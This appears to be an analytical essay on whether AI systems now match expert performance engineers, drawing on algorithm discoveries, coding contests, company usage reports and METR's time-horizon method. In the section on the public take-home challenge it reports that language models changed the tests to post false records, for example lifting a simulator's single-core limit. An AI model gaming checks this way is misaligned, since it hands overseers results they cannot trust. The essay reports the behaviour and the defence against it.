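The clearest test of novelty is a problem that experts have tried and failed to solve. AI has now solved several such problems in the theory of algorithms. In the 3SUM problem, a program must decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had improved both methods only slightly, and many researchers assumed that the exponents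 2 and 3 couldn't be lowered.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, proved that 3SUM can be solved in truly subquadratic time and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) in truly subcubic time, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal research version of Claude discovered the main algorithm without human input in a session of 16 million output tokens. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic methods that relied on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The two researchers simplified and extended the result, and Claude later checked the main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

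The algorithm multiplies a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one. Suppose the first has N rows and D columns and the second has D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The product has N² entries, but the program needs only N²/√D of them. There were two obvious approaches:

- Calculate the needed entries one at a time. Each takes about D multiplications, for a total of N²√D.
- Calculate the whole product by a fast method, which takes at least N² steps because there are N² entries to write down.

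The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than either. Fast methods divide a large multiplication into smaller ones, then divide those again, forming a tree. Claude's algorithm skips any branch that contributes only to unneeded entries. With most methods, skipping branches would save very little, because the needed entries use too many different ones. It works with Arnold Schönhage's 1981 formula because many entries share the same branches.

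Other researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and the shortest-path problem into this problem, to argue that it must be hard too. Because of those conversions, the faster method now also speeds up 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of related problems.

The idea used only old ingredients, but it wasn't obvious. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to skip unneeded work in the same way with other formulas and failed. Muse Wonder's checksums also applied a known technique where experts hadn't. Greenblatt observed in March 2026 that agents were poor at finding better ideas for well-optimized AI research code. By October, at least one unreleased model had found a better idea than leading specialists had, on a problem where a proof could show whether the idea was right.

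Other results followed quickly. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI had published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer than n log n steps. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. According to a later post by Aaronson, they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites their paper, acknowledges the same model's help with some of its proofs.

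These successes show what AI can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. The Anthropic employee was investigating several open problems, and the paper doesn't report how many Claude failed to solve. Open problems also make it hard to separate novelty from difficulty, because a problem that has stayed open for decades is usually both new and hard. Solving one is strong evidence that a system can find new ideas, but we learn very little when it fails. To estimate how often AI matches experts on novel problems, researchers would need to fix the list of problems in advance and record every attempt.

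### Why a lower exponent may not make code faster

The new 3SUM algorithm is a major advance in theory, but an engineer gains nothing from it yet. If each step took the same time in both methods, the new one would be n²/n^1.9992, or n^0.0008, times as fast:

| Numbers in the list | Speedup from the lower exponent alone |
|---|---|
| One million | 1.011× |
| One billion | 1.017× |
| 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe | 1.16× |
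| 10³⁷⁶ | 2× |

The steps don't take the same time. An exponent describes how running time grows with input size but leaves out the constant factor, the amount of work behind each step. If the new method's constant factor were 2% larger than the old one's, the new method would be slower on a list of a billion numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the actual constants "enormous". They think better exponents are possible, and they left out slightly faster versions of their algorithms to keep the paper simple.

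The gain for minimum spanning trees is also small in practice. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites Bernard Chazelle's 2000 method, whose running time includes an extra factor, the inverse Ackermann function. That factor never exceeds 4 for any network that could exist, so removing it can't help much, and a larger constant factor could easily cancel the gain.

The Fourier transform leaves more room for a practical speedup. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, describes a November result that lowers the number of operations from about n log n to about n√(log n). For a million values, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method could in principle need less than a quarter of the operations. But this count also leaves out the constant factor and the time spent moving data through memory, which often determines how fast a kernel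 runs, so somebody still has to write the code and time it to measure the actual speedup.

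## Contests between AI systems and expert engineers

A benchmark such as GSO compares an agent with an engineer who may have stopped as soon as the code was fast enough. In a matched contest, people and AI systems work on the same task under the same time limit and scoring rule, and the people are trying to win. Such a contest is therefore better evidence of parity, although the match is never complete, because an AI system can write thousands of programs while a person writes a few.

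In 2024, METR ran an early contest of this kind, RE-Bench, which gave seven machine-learning research tasks to AI agents and 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, split over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick early progress and then stalled. Later contests suggest that this pattern hasn't lasted. If it had, AI might have matched experts on two-hour tasks long before week-long ones.

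### Anthropic's hiring test

The most detailed record of AI catching up with performance engineers comes from the hiring test that Hume designed for Anthropic in late 2023. About 1,000 candidates took it over the next year and a half, and they could use AI tools, as they would at work.

Candidates speed up a program for an imaginary accelerator. A Python simulator runs the program and counts the clock cycles. The accelerator can carry out many instructions per cycle, some of them on eight numbers at once, and the programmer has to manage its fast memory by hand. The program sends 256 numbers down a tree of stored values for 16 rounds. In each round, for each number, it looks up a value in the tree, mixes it into the number, scrambles the result, and goes left if the result is even or right if it is odd.

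A public entrant's post, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), works out what limits the program's speed. The program looks up a value in a tree for each of 256 numbers in each of 16 rounds, which makes 4,096 lookups. The chip can load only two values per cycle, so loading every value separately would take 2,048 cycles. However, the top four levels of the tree hold only 15 values in total, so a program can load them once, keep them in fast memory and pick the right one with other instructions. Each number passes through those levels twice, so half of the rounds no longer need individual loads, and the limit falls to about 1,024 cycles. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, because about 65,536 operations at up to 60 per cycle take at least 1,092 cycles.

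Claude Opus 4.5 first stopped optimizing at what was probably the 2,048-cycle limit, before Hume told it that a lower count was possible. Most people give up at the same point.

High scores predicted good work, at least in people. The top scorer among the first applicants began optimizing kernels as soon as he joined, and he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. The bug was an overflow in 32-bit index calculations, much like Bloch's. A high score is weaker evidence of such skill in an AI model, because a model can be very good at one kind of task and poor at a closely related one.

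By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored higher if they had given the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate's four-hour result, so Hume wrote a second version that started where the model began to struggle. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly to make scheduling easier. Some months later, Opus 4.5 passed the hiring threshold in under an hour and matched the best human score in two hours.

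The shorter limit probably helped Claude, since people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem. Hume decided against asking candidates to beat Claude's result by a wide margin for the same reason. A person trying to steer Claude would always be working out what it had just done, and the best strategy might be to watch without intervening.

### A redesign that failed and one that worked

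Hume next tried a transposition problem, in which the program had to swap the rows and columns of a table of numbers without causing bank conflicts. These are delays that occur when several reads hit the same section of memory at once. Opus 4.5 avoided the problem by transposing the whole computation instead of the data, which Hume hadn't thought of. This wouldn't have worked in the real case, so he changed the problem to rule it out. The model then got stuck until he gave it a longer thinking budget. It had already learned the tricks for avoiding bank conflicts, presumably from its training data, whereas Hume had worked out his own solution from first principles.

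The puzzles that replaced it use a tiny instruction set, and the aim is to solve them with as few instructions as possible. They have far fewer precedents, and Opus 4.5 failed on the first one, which Hume considered medium-hard. The exam has several separate puzzles, so one lucky idea matters less. Candidates' early scores matched the quality of their past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues outscored them all.

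The puzzles were less realistic. According to Hume, Anthropic's performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, systems design, and working out how to check that a system is correct. He found these skills hard to test objectively in a short exam. So the puzzles exposed a real weakness in Opus 4.5, but it may matter little for most kernels.

Another manager at the company, Rieseberg, explains in *Hunger beats tenure* (2026) why he stopped giving coding interviews in October. He says Claude was better than the candidates at small coding challenges, and his most effective engineers did well at work regardless of their scores. He is judging ordinary product code and offers no data, but his account suggests that the problem with hiring tests extends well beyond one exam.

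### Scores since the test became public

Anthropic released the original test in January 2026 as an open challenge with no time limit. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a public leaderboard for it and lists reference runs by newer models. The table combines these runs with earlier results; fewer cycles are better.

| Cycles | Who or what | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours |
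| 1,990 | GLM 5.2 | 3 hours |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 in an ordinary session, about equal to the best two-hour human result | 2 hours |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 | 48 hours |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 in an improved harness | Many hours |
| 1,218 | The public entrant, February 2026 | No limit |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours |

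Fable 5 needed 18% fewer cycles than the public entrant. Its result is also below the 1,092-cycle minimum for that entrant's method, so the model's code presumably does less arithmetic. Fable 5 achieved this in one four-hour run from a single prompt. Paradigm warns that repeating any of its reference runs might give a different result.

It is unclear whether Fable 5 has passed the best human. In the notes to the released test, Anthropic (2026) called the best human result "substantially better" than 1,363 cycles but declined to give the number. In early February, about two weeks after the release, an engineer's post called *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explained how a program could take fewer than 1,000 cycles, partly by avoiding more than half of the tree lookups. Such posts may be in newer models' training data, which makes those models' scores harder to interpret than Opus 4.5's.

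The post describes the test as an acceptable stand-in for real compiler work, with some large gaps. On the simulated chip, every instruction takes one cycle, there is no cache, and the program never has to branch. Engineers tuning code for a real accelerator spend a lot of effort on instruction timing, caching and branching.

Less capable systems still stop making much progress. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3, slightly better than Opus 4's result after many hours. Two more hours barely improved Gemini's result.

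The open challenge also attracted false records. On the first day, every entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests. In Anthropic's example, a model writes code for several processor cores, sees no speedup, and changes the setting that limits the simulator to one core, as if the limit were a bug. Paradigm guards against this by simulating each entrant's instructions with its own trusted code. It runs each entry on nine sets of random data and scores it by the worst result.

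### The MLSys 2026 kernel contest

The contest at the MLSys conference used real chips, NVIDIA's Blackwell B200s. Teams of up to five people had from late January to late April to produce kernels for them, according to FlashInfer's *MLSys 2026 Competition* (2026). The kernels ran three kinds of operation from recent language models: mixture of experts, which sends each word to a few specialized parts of the model; sparse attention, which looks at only some of the earlier words; and Gated Delta Net, an alternative to ordinary attention that needs less computation.

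A kernel's score was its average speedup over the baseline across all workloads, or zero if it gave a wrong answer on any of them. With two workloads, a kernel that was twice as fast on one and four times as fast on the other would score 3.

There were 245 submissions. Kamahori and colleagues' fully autonomous agents took first place for Gated Delta Net and third for sparse attention, and their human-guided agents took second for Gated Delta Net. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote every line of all three entries. The agents first wrote a correct kernel in Triton, then translated it to CUDA, then used a profiler to find what was slow. For the guided entry, people told the agents what to work on next, usually in a single sentence, and never opened the kernel code.

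FlashInfer judged guided and autonomous entries separately, so the guided entry's second place and the autonomous entry's first place don't show which kernel was faster. The team still describes its guided entry as finishing behind the autonomous one.

The rankings also don't show that the agents beat experts. FlashInfer welcomed handwritten kernels, but it had no category for experts working without AI. Its two categories were for kernels that experts started and agents then improved, and for kernels that agents produced alone. Some entrants weren't specialists. Shui (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Baidu, claims no expertise in GPU kernels and entered mainly to study coding agents.

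Expert work did serve as a baseline, in the form of FlashInfer's own kernels, which engineers use in production. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, the Baidu team reports how its kernels compared with this baseline in its own tests:

| Operation | Agents with human help | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68× | 14.54× |
| Choosing which words sparse attention looks at | 18.05× | 3.81× |
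| Gated Delta Net, reading the prompt | 13.70× | 1.03× |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62× | 0.27× |
| Gated Delta Net, writing the answer | 1.12× | 0.83× |

The baseline seems to have been a fair substitute for an expert on only some of these. FlashInfer's Gated Delta Net kernel for generating the answer was already close to the best version the team found. On sparse attention, the team's kernel was almost 30 times as fast as the baseline because it skipped a lot of the baseline's work. An expert with three months to spend on that kernel would probably have skipped much of it too.

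People helped mostly by collecting reference code from expert-written libraries, building the tests, and switching to another model or programming language when the agents got stuck, rather than by writing kernels. Progress came in a few large jumps after long periods without any. The kernels produced with human guidance were 1.35 to 13.25 times as fast as those the agents produced alone, but the autonomous agents ran in a different harness, which may explain part of the gap.

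### AtCoder's world finals

AtCoder, the Japanese contest site, has let AI systems compete live against some of the world's best contest programmers. In its heuristic contests, everyone works on one problem with no known best answer, like the problems in ALE-Bench. In its algorithm contests, each problem has an exact solution that the program must compute efficiently.

At the 2025 heuristic final, an OpenAI model worked without help for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it only at the last moment. This fits the pattern in RE-Bench. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* puts the winning margin at about 9.5%. Dębiak won while exhausted, having hardly slept during three days of competitions, according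 to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*.

Five months later, an AI agent won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest. The Japanese company Sakana AI entered its ALE-Agent against 804 people in December 2025. Contestants had four hours to write a program that planned production in an imaginary factory, where some machines make apples and others make more machines. The usual approach is to build a reasonable plan and then improve it through many small changes. ALE-Agent also rebuilt large parts of the plan, which let it keep improving the plan when no small change would help. The human runner-up had a similar idea but used fewer kinds of large change.

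The agent called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 4,773 times, about 20 times a minute, at a total cost of around $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models. After reading the agent's logs, he concluded that people still reasoned better about how to build the first plan, and that the agent had won by trying so many things.

At the 2026 finals in July, OpenAI entered and won both divisions. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the heuristic contest ran over two days, and the final ranking depended on inputs that contestants hadn't seen. The organizers had chosen a problem they expected to favor people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Dębiak's rough guess that people would have needed another few days or longer to catch up.

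People overtook the AI within ten hours in the 2025 final, but didn't overtake it in two days in the 2026 final. The finals used different problems, so they don't measure a trend precisely. But if extra time still favored people as strongly as it did in RE-Bench, the longer contest should have helped them.

The algorithm final lasted seven hours and had five problems worth 8,300 points. OpenAI's system solved all five. The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300, and there were two problems that none of them solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system had no internet access and used a model comparable to GPT-5.6 in a small harness. In tests on earlier contests, it had usually solved everything in under an hour. This time it failed repeatedly on the two hardest problems, then solved one after about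 three hours and the other later. These late solutions are as informative as the score, because systems like those in RE-Bench tended to find an answer quickly or never.

AI has also outscored the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a specialized version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, while the top human scored 498.27. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It wrote many different solutions, tested them and revised the promising ones. This method had raised a smaller model's score on the 2025 problems from 291 to 468.

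### How the conditions differ

The contests vary so much in length, human help and opponents that a win in one can mean something quite different from a win in another.

| Contest | Time | Human help for the AI | Opponents | AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test, second version | 2 hours | One hint in the ordinary session | Job applicants, who could use AI | Level with the best |
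| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 10 hours | None | World finalists | Second |
| AtCoder heuristic contest, December 2025 | 4 hours | None reported | 804 people | First |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | 2 days | None reported | World finalists | First |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 7 hours | None reported | 12 world finalists | First |
| MLSys 2026, autonomous category | About 3 months | Setting up the agents | Other teams' agents | No human opponents |

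AtCoder's finals have the strongest human field. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) gives one finalist, eijirou, a rating of 3,281. ALE-Agent's results over all its contests correspond to a rating of 2,592, or 66th place among active users, although it came first in December. A single win is therefore weak evidence of how an agent usually performs. OpenAI's two wins in 2026 are stronger evidence because they came on consecutive days against finalists. But OpenAI sponsored the event and chose to enter it, and companies have little reason to enter contests they expect to lose.

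The finalists are experts at contest programming, which overlaps only partly with performance engineering. They work on short, fully specified problems, while a kernel engineer may spend weeks learning how a new chip behaves. Anthropic's applicants were closer to being the relevant experts, but they had only two hours and worked on a simulated chip. The MLSys contest used real chips and had a long deadline, but no experts competed without AI. None of these contests compared experienced kernel engineers with an autonomous agent working on the same real chip for the same number of weeks.

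Some organizers now let contestants use AI. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a website as fast as possible. The 2026 contest, which attracted 856 teams, allowed unlimited use of AI. One of the problem's designers, whywaita (2026), writes in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that people practicing on old problems had often used agents to quickly beat the original winning scores. The designers worried that the team that spent the most on coding agents would win.

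The contest's designers wrote a problem that an agent couldn't solve just by reading the code. The website served users in Asia, Europe and America, and every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. Users brought in the most new visitors when a key step took no more than 250 milliseconds, so three consecutive database calls to another continent were too slow. The best design kept each region's data in memory on that region's own server. Other problems showed up only in the logs or on the running servers. The designers expected agents to write the code quickly, and they wanted the result to depend on whether a team realized early enough that it had to redesign the system.

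## Evidence from engineers' daily work

Records of engineers' daily work show how AI systems perform on real tasks under a company's own standards. Unlike contest tasks, which organizers choose and write rules for, these tasks come up in the course of work, often in large systems with undocumented quirks, and colleagues have to work with the result. But engineers choose which tasks to give the AI, and the companies that publish the records often sell the AI. The records also rarely include an expert who did the same task without AI to compare against.

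### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how its research staff, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, use coding agents. OpenAI published a second report under the same main title in November.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates of how often agents finished delegated tasks without human help:

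| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 47 failed and 13 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 40/87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. Open-ended tasks are probably the most likely to be uncertain, so the results are more informative about work that is easy to check. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so those figures may not be comparable with September's.

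Requiring an agent to work without human help makes a big difference. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one hint can still save an engineer most of a day. Engineers also ask their colleagues for hints, so requiring an agent to finish without any help is in one way a stricter test than people usually face.

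Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Serving code, such as vLLM, has to be fast, so the 25% is the most relevant figure for performance-critical work.

That figure is lower than the checkable-feedback argument would lead us to expect, since a program can time serving code automatically. This may be because a quick test can't reproduce a real serving system, which runs on many machines under heavy traffic. The code may also have to work with a lot of private software. Or the serving tasks may just have been longer. Without a success rate for engineers on the same tasks, we can't tell how far 25% is from parity.

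OpenAI's staff report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This weakens the hidden-context argument, at least where an agent can find what it needs in the code and logs.

### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

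OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. That alone could produce the whole increase. Suppose agents always succeed on 60% of easy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks that researchers delegate in March are easy, the overall success rate is

0.26 × 0.60 + 0.74 × 0.10 = 0.23

By October the researchers have learned what agents are good at, and 72% of the tasks they delegate are easy:

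0.72 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.46

The rate has doubled although the agents are no better.

The bias can also hide progress. Suppose the agents improve to 80% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, and the researchers respond by delegating harder work, so that only 5% of the tasks are easy. The overall rate would still be 23%, despite the improvement. The September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to have this effect. Sorting tasks by length removes some of the bias, but two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty.

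The agents probably improved, since newer models also did better on fixed benchmarks, but it is unclear how much of the increase from 23% to 46% came from better agents. OpenAI could find out by giving its March and October agents the same tasks.

### Three companies, three measures

Google DeepMind's figures look much less impressive than OpenAI's. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that AI wrote most of the lab's production code in October, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute. Google DeepMind also found no significant speedup in its overall AI progress.

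The two companies' figures could describe the same situation. Suppose engineers make 100 code changes and delegate 26 of them to agents, which finish 12 without help. The agents complete 46% of the delegated changes unaided, and people still have to work on 88% of all 100.

Anthropic uses a third measure, the share of its AI research and development led by Claude. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

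| Company | AI's share | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October | 46% | Delegated tasks of two to four hours | The agent succeeded without human help |
| Anthropic, August | 26% | Research and development work, weighted by human working time | Claude did most of the task from a broad prompt, under supervision |
| Google DeepMind, October | About 12% | Code changes | Nobody steered the AI or contributed |

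These numbers can't be used to rank the companies' agents. Anthropic's measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it allows for supervision, which Google DeepMind might count as steering. A forecast that AI will do "half of all engineering work" could come true years earlier on one of these measures than on another.

### More code and more experiments

OpenAI's researchers are using agents far more than they did a few months ago. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, though some of the increase may reflect more expensive models. The Rundown AI reports that the average researcher's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, which is possible because many researchers run several at once.

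These figures measure activity, and results may grow much more slowly. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that in OpenAI's November charts, lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold while experiments per researcher nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 sees this as a reason to doubt METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. Computing power is one likely bottleneck, since every experiment needs it and writing code faster doesn't provide more.

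Other software companies seem to have a similar problem. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms in which coding agents substantially increased the amount of code developers wrote, but not the amount of software the firms released. Slashdot suggests that human review is the bottleneck. If so, an agent could match an engineer at writing code and still add little to what a firm releases, because somebody has to check the agent's code.

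OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep using frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The AI Futures Project uses a similar test for its Automated Coder milestone, which requires that a company would rather give up all its software engineers than stop using AI. Forty percent is a large share, but the choice was hypothetical, and a team might give up its least experienced members first. In interviews, researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

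### Rewriting large programs

The most striking accounts from 2026 describe AI rewriting entire programs. Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a low-level programming language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated the program into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully.

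GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of the work with a team's support and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, not counting wages. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

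Rewrites are easier than their size suggests because the engineers who wrote the old program already made most of the difficult decisions. The old program shows what the new one should do, how the parts fit together and which odd inputs need special treatment. A faithful translation of the bank's payment program would keep the rule about blank country fields even if the agent didn't know why it was there.

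The old program can also serve as part of the verifier, because a tester can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs automatically, which makes huge numbers of tests practical. If a translation error affects one random input in a million, testing five million random inputs has a better than 99% chance of finding it. Rust's compiler also rejects many common memory-handling mistakes before the program runs.

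This kind of comparison can miss a bug that the new program copies from the old one, such as Bloch's binary search bug, because the outputs still match. A mismatch can also be hard to interpret when several parts of a program run at once, because even the old version may behave differently from one run to the next.

The rewrites are strong evidence for Greenblatt's claim that agents can complete very large tasks if the results are easy to check, but weaker evidence about expert skill. Nobody had a human team do the same rewrite, so the estimate of a year or two is one engineer's judgment. Both companies had an interest in a good result, since GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. A harder test would be to ask an agent to design a program like Bun without showing it the original.

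### Chip designs and production kernels

OpenAI's work with AMD comes closer to the most demanding kinds of engineering. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports a 14% gain in power, performance and area, which chip designers have to trade off. For example, a smaller circuit is cheaper to make but may run more slowly. The companies reportedly did a year's worth of development in less than five months, which would be at least about 2.4 times the usual speed. OpenAI's models also helped with AMD's new CPUs.

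Chip design suits AI in some ways, because software can check a circuit's behavior and estimate its size and power use before manufacturing. The standard is also high, since a mistake in a finished chip can be very expensive to fix. But AMD's engineers and OpenAI's models worked together, so the result reflects their combined work. A comparison with a second team of AMD engineers, improving the same design for the same five months without AI, would be more informative.

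AMD also describes joint work with OpenAI on compilers and on ROCm, its software for programming GPUs, along with the use of Codex and other agents to help write GPU code. "Help" could mean anything from filling in routine lines to designing a kernel. OpenAI plans to use 6 gigawatts' worth of AMD GPUs, so both companies benefit from good news about the partnership.

One of the clearest results for kernels already in production came in 2025, when Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up matrix multiplication in the training of its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly generates and tests variations of a program, improved the rule for dividing each matrix into tiles. The kernels became 23% faster on average than with a rule designed by experts, and total training time fell by 1%. A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so these kernels must have accounted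 for only about 5% of the training time.

AlphaEvolve improved on expert work in code that a company depends on, but the gain was narrow. Engineers had chosen the problem and built the test, and AlphaEvolve had to improve only one rule in an existing kernel. Meta's KernelEvolve covers a wider range of work, and Meta reports that it cuts kernel development from weeks to hours.

Production is a harder test than a benchmark in one respect, because live traffic includes inputs and conditions that testers didn't anticipate. But a rare fault can still go unnoticed for a long time, as did the compiler bug that corrupted some answers from Anthropic's models in 2025. Companies also tend to publicize the kernels they adopted rather than the ones they rejected, so success stories don't show how often an agent's kernel is good enough to use.

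### Developers who know their own code

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because researchers decide at random when engineers may use AI. In 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

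The models were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown result is out of date. But the developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to be cautious about surveys such as OpenAI's, and about an engineer's estimate of how long a rewrite would have taken by hand.

Familiarity with the code probably contributed to the slowdown. A developer who has worked on a project for five years often knows at once which file to change and which old decisions to leave alone, but explaining this to an AI takes time. Every participant knew their project well, so the trial couldn't measure how much this mattered. A better test would give the same tasks to veterans and newcomers, each with and without AI.

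METR (2025) separately tested agents working alone on real open-source tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks (±19 percentage points). A smaller share was ready to merge, as METR also found in its later study of AI patches. Some standards that the tests don't cover, such as those for documentation, are written down, but developers learn others only from years of having their changes accepted or rejected.

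By early 2026, newer models had probably turned the slowdown into a speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its February update, in which new data suggested that AI now made developers materially faster, but METR no longer trusted its method to measure the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and the developer withholds the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no speedup.

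Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. A task may then take three hours from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, so it is no longer clear which figure to compare with the time the task would take without AI.

Engineers' advantage from knowing their own code may be shrinking. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete picture of how the program works. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. If engineers no longer know their own systems in detail, AI will more easily match them on old, poorly documented code, and it could reach parity partly because the human standard has fallen.

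In November, METR piloted a different design, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everybody had the same task, so nobody could withhold the tasks that suited AI best. Participants had to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Because several agents could run at once, METR measured time in active human hours, up to eight. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

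The pilot provides direct evidence about performance-critical code, but from only one task. Everyone in it had an AI model, so 1.8 does not measure the uplift from AI, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A test of parity would need two more groups: expert engineers working without AI, and agents working without people.

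## Extrapolating from capability trends

Records of daily work cover only a few months at a few companies, so forecasters need a measurement that goes back further to estimate a date for parity. Many use METR's time horizon, which has grown quickly and fairly steadily since 2019. But METR measures it on well-specified tasks and usually quotes it at a 50% success rate, whereas much hard code is hard because of rare failures and unfamiliar problems. Using the time horizon to forecast parity on such code requires extra assumptions, which can move the date by years.

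### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

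log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and the logarithm on the left is the natural one. A stronger agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.8 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or just over four hours. The predicted success rate is then 65% on tasks half as long and 35% on tasks twice as long.

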